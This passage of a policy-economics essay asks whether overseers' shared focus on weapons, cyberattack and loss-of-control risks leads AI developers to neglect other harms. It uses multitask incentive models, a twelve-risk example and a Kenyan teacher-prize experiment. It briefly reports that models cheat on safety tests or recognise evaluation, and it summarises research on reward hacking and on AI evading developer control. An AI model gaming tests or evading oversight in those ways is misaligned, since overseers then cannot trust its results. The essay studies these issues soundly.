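# Do shared AI safety criteria leave other risks unguarded?

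## The claim and what would show it true or false

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, now answer to several overseers at once. An overseer is any body that checks a developer's safety work: a regulator, a government institute, an outside evaluator or a rating organisation. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, California has its own frontier AI law, and public institutes and private evaluators test models. Most of these bodies look for the same few dangers: whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it could escape its developer's control.

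A developer can therefore satisfy nearly all of its overseers with one programme of work. That avoids duplication, but safety staff, computing time and managers' attention are limited. If every outside check concerns the same dangers, a developer has a stronger reason to devote these resources to those dangers than to, say, users' emotional dependence on chatbots or discrimination in hiring software. Its competitors face the same checks and have the same reasons, so some problems may get too little attention across the whole industry.

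*Shared criteria* are the risk categories, tests and thresholds that most overseers have in common. A risk is *covered* if it is named and checked under these criteria, and *uncovered* otherwise.

### The list in late 2026

In the EU, the list is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that turns the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models into concrete steps. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that a developer that signs the Code gains a presumption of compliance with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber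 offence; and harmful manipulation, which means the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks themselves. How much this open-ended duty matters depends on what they write in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

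California's Senate Bill 53, which passed in September 2025, relies on a definition of "catastrophic risk". A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't include manipulation, or harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois.

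US federal proposals are similar. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), published by Representative Trahan's office, begins its definition of catastrophic risk with the same 50 people and $1 billion. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers against a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The list is plainest in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal for federal agencies to set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the existing levels for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Examiners would work inside the companies, but only on national security, not on content moderation or business decisions. Developers describe the dangers similarly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists cyber offence,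 biological misuse, autonomy and alignment as the concerns that increasingly capable systems raise.

So the common core is weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, with manipulation added in Europe. The agreement has limits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that American and international rules converge on four measures that developers must take, such as keeping a safety framework, but two overseers could require identical measures for different risks. One American list was also secret for at least a while. CBS News (2026), in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. And some legislators want something broader. In October the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)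 announced principles for dealing with catastrophic risks "and other AI harms". In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs called the bill that she and two colleagues outlined in November "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections. If states adopted different ones, the criteria would become less shared.

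### Bad measurement and omission

People who worry about checklists usually cite Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, when a school under pressure over test scores teaches to the test, the scores go up but no longer show how much the pupils know.

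Applied to AI oversight, the law covers two distinct failures. The first is bad measurement of a risk that is on the list. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Emissions were what the regulator wanted to control, but the reading was false. Similarly, in AI, benchmark questions leak into training data, and models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated.

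The other failure is omission. A developer can measure biological and cyber risk honestly and accurately, reduce both, and still do little about a danger that no overseer checks. Better tests for the listed risks would not fix this, and could make it worse if they take up even more staff. The worry about shared criteria is about omission, so the plentiful evidence that models cheat on safety tests neither supports nor weakens it.

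### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that shared criteria cause other risks to be neglected can mean at least three things, and evidence that would establish the mildest would do little to support the others.

- **Relative neglect.** Uncovered risks get a smaller share of safety effort than covered ones. Their absolute amount need not fall.
- **Crowding out.** Effort on uncovered risks falls below what it would have been without the shared criteria.
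- **A system-level gap.** Every developer neglects the same uncovered risks, because all of them respond to the same criteria, and nobody else makes up the difference.

Some invented numbers show how far apart relative neglect and crowding out can be. Suppose that effort is a count of safety staff.

| Developer | Without the criteria (covered / uncovered) | With the criteria (covered / uncovered) | Share on uncovered risks |
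|---|---|---|---|
| Hires extra people for the list | 60 / 40 | 120 / 40 | 40% → 25% |
| Has a fixed headcount | 60 / 40 | 85 / 15 | 40% → 15% |
| Would otherwise have cut safety work | 20 / 10 | 80 / 20 | 33% → 20% |

All three developers show relative neglect both before and after the criteria arrive, since a company may well care more about bioweapons than about bias without any prompting. Only the developer with a fixed headcount shows crowding out. At the developer that would otherwise have cut safety work, uncovered risks get a smaller share of the safety staff but twice as many people as they would without the criteria. An outsider sees only the column with the criteria in force and can't use it to tell the three cases apart.

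Relative neglect is thus the easy claim to test. One could count staff, computing time or published evaluations, though what a developer publishes may be a poor guide to what it does. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found a related imbalance: far more resources and attention go to assessing models before release than to monitoring them afterwards. This finding about shares does not show how much monitoring there would have been if overseers had cared less about testing before release.

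Testing for crowding out requires an estimate of what developers would have done without the criteria. One could compare developers' effort before and after the criteria, or compare developers that are subject to a rule with those that are not. Harmful manipulation offers a third test because it is on the European list but not California's. If lists steer effort, developers that signed the Code should test for manipulation more than they did before and more than non-signatories do, and some unlisted risk should have received less effort. The same models ship in both markets, though, so a non-signatory could learn from signatories' work, which would make the difference between them harder to detect.

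Any such comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the criteria came partly from developers themselves. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice", and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the post that announced its June proposal, recommends building national rules on the "emerging consensus" in state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, likewise welcomes the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward a common baseline. If legislators copied what companies were already doing, then lopsided effort at those companies is partly a cause of the criteria. Second, the dangers themselves have grown. Singer and colleagues note that models have found and exploited previously unknown software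 vulnerabilities, a risk that was hypothetical not long ago. Any sensible developer would have put more people on cyber risk in 2026, whatever the law required.

Safety work on a covered risk can also reduce an uncovered one. For example, a monitoring system that a company builds to catch bioweapon queries might catch fraud too. Where this spillover is large, a fall in staff working on uncovered risks overstates the fall in protection.

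A system-level gap is the hardest of the three to establish. If ten developers each neglected a different risk, the other nine would still cover it. Developers could also neglect the same risk for reasons unrelated to overseers, since they hire from the same small pool of researchers and read the same papers. The evidence would have to show that developers' gaps are more alike than they would be under varied criteria, and that others do not fill them. Others might fill them, since academics study many risks that no frontier law mentions, and the EU AI Act has separate rules for prohibited practices and for high-risk uses.

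### Who makes the argument

Nobody among the main authors on this subject states all three claims. They supply pieces.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that rules for new technology seldom name what lawmakers care about. They name a proxy that is easier to define, and the rule fails when the proxy doesn't match the purpose. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls a rule underinclusive when it leaves out conduct that its purpose would include. The paper's starkest example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote a detailed royalty scheme for them, with a definition that excluded recordings on computer hard drives. A court later held that the law did not cover the MP3 player, and the Act was obsolete within six years of its passage.

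A short list of AI risks is a proxy in the same sense. It stands for "serious harm from advanced AI" and may come to fit that purpose badly as the technology changes. But a gap in a rule is different from a shift of effort toward what the rule covers. The 1992 Act did not cover MP3 players, but it did not lead their makers to take resources away from anything. The paper's account of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a closer parallel. The treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit. The Soviet Union did shape its conduct to the wording, but it was evading a ban on a danger the treaty covered, whereas the worry about AI developers is that they will comply fully and do nothing more.

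Gasser and colleagues are mostly concerned with bad measurement. Their "measurement trap" is a faster form of Goodhart's law, in which benchmarks feed into the training signal, so a model can adapt to its test without anyone deciding to game it. One part of the essay also covers what measures omit. They want oversight bodies to ask regularly whether the categories that define good outcomes still fit, as well as whether developers are meeting them, and they want every major evaluation framework to lapse unless someone renews it. In their example, an overseer judges a platform by user engagement, and the platform's AI learns to favour divisive posts because those keep people scrolling. Pursuing the target there causes the unmeasured harm, which is worse than neglecting it. It would take separate evidence to show that work on biosecurity or cyber defence does anything similar.

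*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to the system-level claim, though by way of a remedy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with deep access should verify what developers say about safety. They warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and they want audit criteria protected from gaming. Their scope is much wider than the shared list. Besides deliberate misuse and information security, auditors would examine unintended behaviour, including ordinary errors that harm users, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Individual audits could stay narrow under their plan, provided the audits together covered each company's digital systems, hardware and governance. The same reasoning explains why sharing criteria matters for risks, since narrow checks do little damage if they leave out different things.

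These works offer a plausible mechanism, which economists have formalised as the problem of a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can observe only some of them. None of the works measures how developers divide their effort.

### Why a short list might be right

Shared criteria may be meant to concentrate effort on certain risks. A danger that could kill thousands deserves more effort than one that embarrasses a company, and an overseer with a small staff can't cover every risk at once. Schauer's example of the speed limit applies here. "Drive safely" is closer to what the state wants than "55 miles per hour", but drivers can follow the number and police can enforce it, which is often worth having even if the limit is sometimes wrong for the conditions. Likewise, a developer could easily claim to have met a duty to "address all serious risks".

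This is a good answer to anyone who objects to relative neglect as such, but a weaker answer to crowding out, because it assumes that what the list leaves out is less serious. Some risks are left out for other reasons. California's law excludes cumulative harm, however large the total, because of the kind of incident it covers, and the November proposal puts content moderation outside its examiners' remit.

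The more damaging objection is that without the criteria there might be less safety work of every kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments", with no external standard to prevent it. The group campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has a reason to judge the record harshly. But if it is even roughly right, the fair comparison is with a developer already retreating from its safety commitments, as in the table's last row, and the criteria may be sustaining work on the risks they don't cover as well as on those they do. The paper also says that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. Criteria that require so little may have neither sustained much safety work nor drawn much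 away from other risks.

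## Theory: when checking some risks draws effort from others

Economists have studied this mechanism for more than thirty years, mostly in the work of teachers, salespeople and builders. The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In the model, an employer or other principal wants an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example was the dispute at the time over whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Standardised tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking. Critics said that teachers would drop whatever the tests missed, and that a flat salary would be better.

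The agent in the model splits effort among tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole split. The principal sees a noisy signal of the measured tasks and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom let the agent do some work willingly, as teachers do when they teach more than the exam requires, whereas economists had usually assumed that nobody works without a bonus. As a result, a bonus for one task can draw effort away from another that the agent was already doing without one.

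### One developer and two risks

An AI developer can take the teacher's place in this model, and an overseer the school's. The developer spends effort x on a covered risk, such as bioweapons, and effort y on an uncovered one, such as users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. Each unit of either effort is worth b to the developer even without an overseer, because accidents drive away customers and staff care about preventing accidents. The overseer adds a reward s, such as an avoided fine or a better rating, for each unit of x but nothing for y.

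The effort costs the company (x² + y²)/2 + cxy. The squares make each further unit of work dearer than the one before. The last term links the two risks. If c is positive, work on one makes work on the other more expensive; if c is negative, it makes it cheaper. The developer therefore maximises

(b + s)x + by − (x² + y²)/2 − cxy.

At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either risk is worth exactly what it costs:

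x + cy = b + s

y + cx = b

Solving the pair, for any c between −1 and 1, gives

x = (b + s − cb)/(1 − c²)

y = (b − c(b + s))/(1 − c²)

The condition for y can also be written y = b − cx, which doesn't include the overseer's reward. Checks therefore affect the uncovered risk only by increasing covered work, and each extra unit of covered work reduces uncovered work by c units. With b = 1, the efforts are as follows.

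| Link between the risks | No checks (s = 0): x / y | Moderate checks (s = 0.5): x / y | Strong checks (s = 1): x / y | Uncovered share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete (c = 0.5) | 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.33 / 0.33 | 2 / 0 | 50% → 20% → 0% |
| Unrelated (c = 0) | 1 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 50% → 40% → 33% |
| Help each other (c = −0.5) | 2 / 2 | 2.67 / 2.33 | 3.33 / 2.67 | 50% → 47% → 44% |

When work on the two risks competes, checks crowd out work on the uncovered risk, and strong enough checks end it. When the two kinds of work are unrelated, the uncovered risk is neglected only in relative terms, because work on it (y) stays at 1 while work on the covered risk (x) doubles. When they help each other, the benefit spills over, and a developer under strong checks does a third more work on the uncovered risk than it would without any checks. The uncovered risk's share of effort falls in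 every row, so shares alone can't distinguish crowding out from spillover.

Even without a negative c, covered work can protect directly against the uncovered risk. If each unit of covered work gives k units of this protection, as with the bioweapon monitor that also catches fraud, total protection against the uncovered risk is y + kx, which equals b + (k − c)x. This total rises with the overseer's pressure whenever k is larger than c, even if the developer is moving people off the uncovered risk. Finding the sizes of k and c takes experiments.

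For AI developers, there are reasons to expect either sign. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, tests use computing time that could go to training, and managers have limited time before a release, all of which raise c. Evaluation software, access controls and monitoring lower it because each serves many risks at once. Crowding out is probably worst just after new criteria arrive, because a company can hire people to meet a new requirement over two years but not in the weeks before a release.

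Some models assume from the start that tasks compete for effort. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems themselves. The agent is a model in training, the principal is its designer, and the evaluation covers only some dimensions of good work. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's aims, which it has absorbed to some degree. Wang and Huang proved that such an agent puts no more than the ideal amount of effort into any unevaluated dimension, and normally less. For instance, if two dimensions are equally important but only one is evaluated, the evaluation accounts for half of the agent's motivation, and returns grow with the square root of effort, then the unevaluated dimension gets a fifth of the budget instead of the ideal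 half.

The proof relies heavily on the fixed budget. If a company also had a fixed budget for safety, every hour spent on the list would come from other safety work, and the proof would carry over with little change. A company that can enlarge its safety budget has another way to respond, shown in the middle row of the table. Wang and Huang note that if effort on an evaluated dimension also improves an unevaluated one, the shortfall shrinks, but it disappears only if the overlap is complete.

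They also give an argument that applies to any list of fixed length. As an AI agent gains tools, there are more ways for pairs of them to go wrong together. If every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 things to get right, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. Evaluation budgets usually grow much more slowly, so the evaluated fraction shrinks towards zero. But this fraction counts all risks equally, and the evaluated ones could still account for nearly all of the danger.

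### What an overseer should do about it

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly the principal should reward the measured task. Let B₁ be what a unit of covered work is worth to the public, and B₂ the same for uncovered work. If the overseer can measure covered work without error, their formula reduces in this example to

s = B₁ − cB₂.

Suppose the two risks compete, with c at 0.5, and matter equally, with B₁ and B₂ both 1. The best reward is then 0.5, half of what the covered risk alone would justify. If the uncovered risk matters twice as much as the covered one, the best reward is zero. If it matters more than that, the best reward is negative, because the public would gain if the developer did less about the covered risk. When work on one risk helps with the other, with c at −0.5, the best reward is 1.5, more than the covered risk alone would justify. Measurement error moves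 the best reward towards zero in each case.

In the extreme case, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder's cost depends only on total attention, however it is divided (c = 1 in the developer example), and a job done with no care is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract then pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, since any bonus would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline. They used this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, whereas contracts for commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

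The flat fee works only because the builder will do a decent job for it. By analogy, an overseer might do best to check nothing and trust the developer, but only if the developer has some motive, b, to reduce a risk without being made to. If b is zero and reducing one risk doesn't help reduce the other, the developer ignores the uncovered risk whether or not anyone checks the covered one, so checking has no effort to crowd out. Crowding out is therefore mainly a worry about conscientious developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation charges that the leading companies have retreated from their own commitments. If correct, this weakens the case for worrying about crowding out and strengthens the case for binding rules.

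Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a less drastic remedy: separating the tasks. They found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives. An AI company could likewise give a team that works on unlisted harms its own budget, which managers may not divert when an audit is due. This would bring c closer to zero for staff time, but it would do less for computing time, which the whole company shares, or for the attention of the executives who decide on a release.

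### Why uncovered risks need not be abandoned

A theorem from AI research looks much more alarming. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a powerful AI system whose objective covers only some of the things people care about. In their model, people want more of each of the world's attributes, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. If the system keeps raising its score on the objective until it settles at a best state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value.

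The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum in the highest-scoring state. The system could then lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the original state was not the highest-scoring one.

Their example is a service that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20, and none can go below zero. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality will push those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero. The measured part rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

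How bad the outcome can get depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other main theorem gives the exact condition under which every incomplete objective can lead to unlimited loss. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, this holds if each attribute has diminishing returns.

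If we treat shared safety criteria as the incomplete objective and an AI company as the AI system, the theorem seems to imply that developers will put no resources into risks the criteria don't cover. But the theorem depends on assumptions that fit a company badly, some worse than others.

Unlike the AI system in the theorem, companies usually have their own reasons to care about the omitted attributes. Customers can leave, injured people can sue over a harm that no frontier law mentions, and employees can object or resign. These pressures make up b, and they are why y can settle above zero in the table, but they don't protect every risk equally. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build AI agents for users, found that they focused more on risks close to the product's purpose, such as poor reliability, than on wider ones such as job displacement or privacy. They did more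 about a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or a client's needs. Suppose that b is 1 for the covered risk but only 0.6 for the uncovered one, with c still at 0.5. Without checks, the developer's effort is now 0.93 on the covered risk and only 0.13 on the uncovered one, and a reward of 0.2 is enough to reduce the latter to zero. The risks most exposed to crowding out are therefore those that customers don't notice, which companies would have neglected anyway.

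Another assumption is that the system keeps optimising until no improvement is left. AI criteria mostly work through thresholds. A developer that has shown that its model is below a danger level, or that its safeguards are adequate, gains little from showing it again. A threshold can be modelled by replacing the reward s with a required minimum X of covered work. If X is higher than the covered work the developer would have done anyway, its uncovered work is b − cX. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the developer would do 0.67 of covered work without a requirement, so a requirement of 0.5 changes nothing. A requirement of 1 lowers uncovered work from 0.67 to 0.5, and a requirement of 2 ends it. Weak criteria therefore can't crowd out much uncovered work. A possible exception is paperwork, because proving that a risk is low takes staff time without lowering the risk.

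The assumption of limited resources holds for a developer about to release a model, but less so as the developer hires more people. Overseers have partial control over the last assumption, that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed what happens when a human gives the system a new objective at regular intervals, always naming the attributes that matter most at the margin in the current state of the world. Each step makes people better off, provided that the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between updates. This result gives some theoretical support to Gasser and colleagues' proposal that evaluation frameworks should lapse unless someone renews them. Updating often enough may be difficult, since legislatures revise statutes far more slowly than companies release models.

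Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the loss disappears if the system must leave all omitted attributes unchanged, though they concede that this rule is hard to apply when those attributes are numerous and unknown. The equivalent for a company would be a rule against cutting work on uncovered risks while it expands work on covered ones.

How general the theorem is matters less here than it does for AI alignment, because a shared list of risks leaves things out, and the original theorem covers objectives that do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that an objective might instead mention everything people value but describe it too simply. The paper also studies objectives with other flaws. It proves that if the world has finitely many states and people rate none of them as perfect, a mistaken rating of one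 state is enough to allow a catastrophe when the system optimises without limit. Lengthening the list would not help with that, and the paper recommends limiting how hard the system optimises.

### Three overseers and twelve risks

With one developer and one overseer, the question of agreement among overseers doesn't arise. Suppose instead there are twelve risks and three overseers, each with enough staff to check four. They can all check the same four or divide the twelve among themselves.

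Suppose a developer's effort on each risk is 0.2 plus 0.3 for each overseer that checks it, and the chance that the risk causes harm is 0.1 × exp(−2 × effort). A risk that nobody checks has a 6.7% chance of causing harm. One check lowers this to 3.7%, a second to 2.0% and a third to 1.1%. Total effort is 6 units under both arrangements, so they differ only in where the effort goes. Effort on unchecked risks stays at 0.2, so there is no crowding out here either.

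| Expected harm | All check the same four | Each checks a different four |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve risks equally harmful | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Four risks ten times as harmful, all four on the shared list | 0.98 | 1.77 |
| The same, but only three of them on the list | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| The same, but only two of them on the list | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| The same, but none of them on the list | 2.99 | 1.77 |

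If the risks are equally harmful, dividing them among the overseers is better, because the first check on a risk does more good than the third. If the four on the list are ten times as harmful as the others, sharing the list is much better. The two approaches do equally well when the listed risks are about 2.4 times as harmful. Overlap that looks wasteful can therefore be the right policy when it falls on the worst dangers, and a bioweapon attack is surely more than 2.4 times as bad as many of the harms that frontier laws leave out.

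In the rest of the table, overseers may have misjudged which four risks are the worst. A list that includes three of them still beats dividing the risks up, but a list that includes only two does not. Dividing the risks gives 1.77 whichever four turn out to be serious, so it protects against a mistaken list. The case against shared criteria therefore depends on how well the overseers chose, and on how confident anyone can be in that choice when AI's dangers change from year to year.

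The numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions behind them favour the shared list. Each overseer adds the same 0.3 of effort even when two others check the same thing, but a developer might hand all three the same report. If only the first check on a risk has any effect, a shared list gives its four risks no more effective effort than division would and leaves the other eight with less, so division is better however harmful the four are. Overseers might also relax because others are looking. An audit takes effort from the body that conducts it but benefits everyone who shares the concern, so each overseer has some reason to leave the work to the rest. If heavy checks crowded out all effort on the eight unchecked risks, each would have a 10% chance of causing harm, and expected harm in the table's first row would be 0.84 under the shared list.

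On the other hand, the example assumes that every overseer is equally skilled at every risk. An institute that can judge a cyberattack test may have nobody who understands emotional dependence, and a division of labour that assigned it to that risk would waste its staff.

Overseers can also check different companies for the same danger. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for some use, such as medical screening. The creator brings the product to some level of safety, the specialist can raise it further, and the two share the revenue. To see how a rule can backfire, suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety and is split evenly, and that each company pays 0.25 times the square of the increase it makes. Without regulation, each adds 1, so the product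 reaches 2 and each company earns 0.75.

If a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver safety of at least 1.8, which is below the product's current level of 2, the creator can do nothing and know that the specialist must make up the difference. Safety then falls to 1.8. The creator's profit rises to 0.9, and the specialist's falls to 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. Laufer and colleagues found that a standard on the specialist alone can lower safety in this way across a wide range of settings, and that suitable standards on both companies can raise safety above the unregulated level and leave both better off.

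This complicates the hope that others will fill the gaps that frontier developers leave. Suppose the law holds employers and software vendors responsible for discrimination in hiring, while checks on frontier developers cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developers then have a reason to leave preventing discrimination to the vendors, and if the vendors' standard is low, total protection may be lower than with no regulation. In the model, this happens only when the standard is weak. A standard well above the unregulated level raises safety as long as the specialist can afford to meet it.

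### Overseers who pull against each other

Economists call an arrangement with several principals and one agent common agency. They usually find that principals who act separately give weaker incentives than they would if they acted together. Suppose that one overseer cares about cyberattack and another about manipulation, and that the two kinds of work compete for the same staff. Each overseer gains if the developer does less of the other's work, so each would like to reward work on its own concern and penalise work on the other's. The penalties partly cancel the rewards, and the developer has less reason to do either. In this model, a shared list has a benefit that the twelve-risk example leaves out, because overseers who want the same thing don't weaken each other's incentives.

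The finding applies only partly to AI safety, because no regulator can fine a developer for working on a risk that another body oversees. But overseers can compete for the developer's time with separate forms, deadlines and requests for access.

The weakening is also not inevitable. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman proved in *Common Agency and Coordination* that when everyone has complete information, several principals can still lead the agent to an efficient action. Complete information is a strong assumption here, because developers know far more about their models than overseers do. *Incentives in Common Agency* is closer to the AI case, since it assumes hidden effort, several tasks and principals who disagree. It proposes contingent monitoring and concludes that principals may then coordinate so well that the agent treats the tasks as complementary sources of income. In the developer's model,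 this would be like deliberately turning a positive c negative. The result requires the agent's risk aversion to fall fast enough as the agent gets richer, which nobody has established for AI companies.

### Keeping the test secret

Overseers who can check only a few risks might keep the others from being neglected by not announcing which ones they will check. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who don't know which part of the syllabus will be examined must learn all of it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, showed that this argument holds only under some conditions. He compared a school test to police patrols on a road. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down only there. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the chance of a fine is too small to slow down at all.

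The same arithmetic applies to the twelve risks. Suppose that an overseer can test for four, that failing a test costs the developer 30, and that preparing for one risk costs 8. If the overseer announces the four, the developer prepares for those and ignores the rest. If the overseer picks four at random and keeps them secret, each risk has a one in three chance of being tested. Ignoring a risk then carries an expected penalty of 10, which is more than 8, so the developer prepares for all twelve. But if preparation costs 12 per risk, the developer still prepares for four announced risks and prepares for none if the selection is secret. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test requires when pupils find learning hard, and that vaguer requirements suit pupils who learn easily.

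This suggests that keeping tests secret suits cases where AI developers can address a risk cheaply or overseers can impose penalties of at least three times the cost of the work. Expensive work, such as laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices with biology, would need an announced requirement. Overseers could also announce a few costly tests in advance and reserve the right to test for anything else without notice.

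The White House testing framework, which CBS News found was still unpublished in September, could have made developers prepare for a wider range of risks, but only if they thought it might contain something unusual. A developer that expects tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control will prepare for those whether or not it has seen the document. To broaden effort, an overseer would have to be known to test outside the usual list from time to time.

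When resources are too thin to deter anyone if spread out, concentrating them unpredictably may work better. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimise crime can do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance. An AI overseer could similarly choose one risk outside the shared criteria each year for close examination. Crackdowns may even suit safety work better than speeding, because drivers can speed again when the police leave, but a developer may keep the tests and staff it acquires during an examination.

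Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examined a subtler kind of secrecy, in which the agent knows that both of two tasks count but not which will count for more. The principal wants balanced effort on both, but only the agent knows which task it finds easier. If the rules are open and both tasks earn the same reward, the agent does only the easier one. If the principal instead pays extra for the task that one type of agent finds harder, the other type, who finds it easier, will put all its effort into it. Ederer and colleagues proved that no menu of simple open contracts can get both types to work on both tasks.

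Suppose instead that the principal commits to tossing a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns the higher rate. An agent who dislikes risk will then hedge by doing some of each. But the agent also bears more risk and wants higher pay for it. Under some conditions, such as when the agent only slightly prefers one task, the more balanced effort is worth the higher pay. Open rules are better if the agent has no private knowledge, if the agent doesn't mind risk much, or if the principal doesn't care enough about balance.

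Developers certainly know better than overseers which risks take less effort to reduce. The other conditions are more doubtful. A very large company may treat an uncertain fine as a cost of business, and an overseer that thinks bioweapons are far more dangerous than anything else has no reason to want balanced effort. The coin toss's advantage also depends on comparing it with simple open contracts, which pay in proportion to performance. Overseers can instead set a separate minimum for each risk they can measure, so they may not need the coin toss to get some work on all of them. None of these schemes helps with risks that overseers can't measure. If a developer knows that no accepted test exists for, say, harm that builds up slowly across millions of users, it can leave that harm out of its preparations whether or not overseers announce which risks they will check.

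## Controlled experiments on workers, teachers and AI models

In the developer's model, the effect of checks on an uncovered risk depends on c, how much work on covered risks competes with work on the uncovered one, and on k, how much covered work also protects against the uncovered risk. Experiments on people can seldom measure c and k separately, but they can measure k − c, the change in the unrewarded outcome for each unit of improvement in the rewarded one. Economists have done this by paying teachers or workers for one outcome and measuring another. Their results range from a clear gain on the unrewarded outcome to a clear loss.

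### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya, all with below-average exam results. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in a randomly chosen half of them. The prizes ranged from $26 bed linen to a $51 suit, or 21% to 43% of a month's salary. They went to all the upper-grade teachers in schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, on the district exams. Pupils who missed an exam got a very low score, so teachers had no reason to keep weak pupils away.

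By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the others. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) About two-thirds of that gain came from more pupils sitting the exam, although the dropout rate did not change. Among pupils who sat the exam, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations.

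The charity also set exams that didn't count towards the prizes. In the second year, pupils mostly had to write in their answers on these exams instead of choosing from a list, and the prizes had about zero effect on their scores. Teachers were absent as often as before, roughly one day in five, and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. A year after the prizes ended, the gain on the formula had gone.

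So teachers did more of what the formula rewarded and about the same amount of everything else. The unrewarded work was neglected in relative terms but not crowded out, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss. For the charity's exams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.11.

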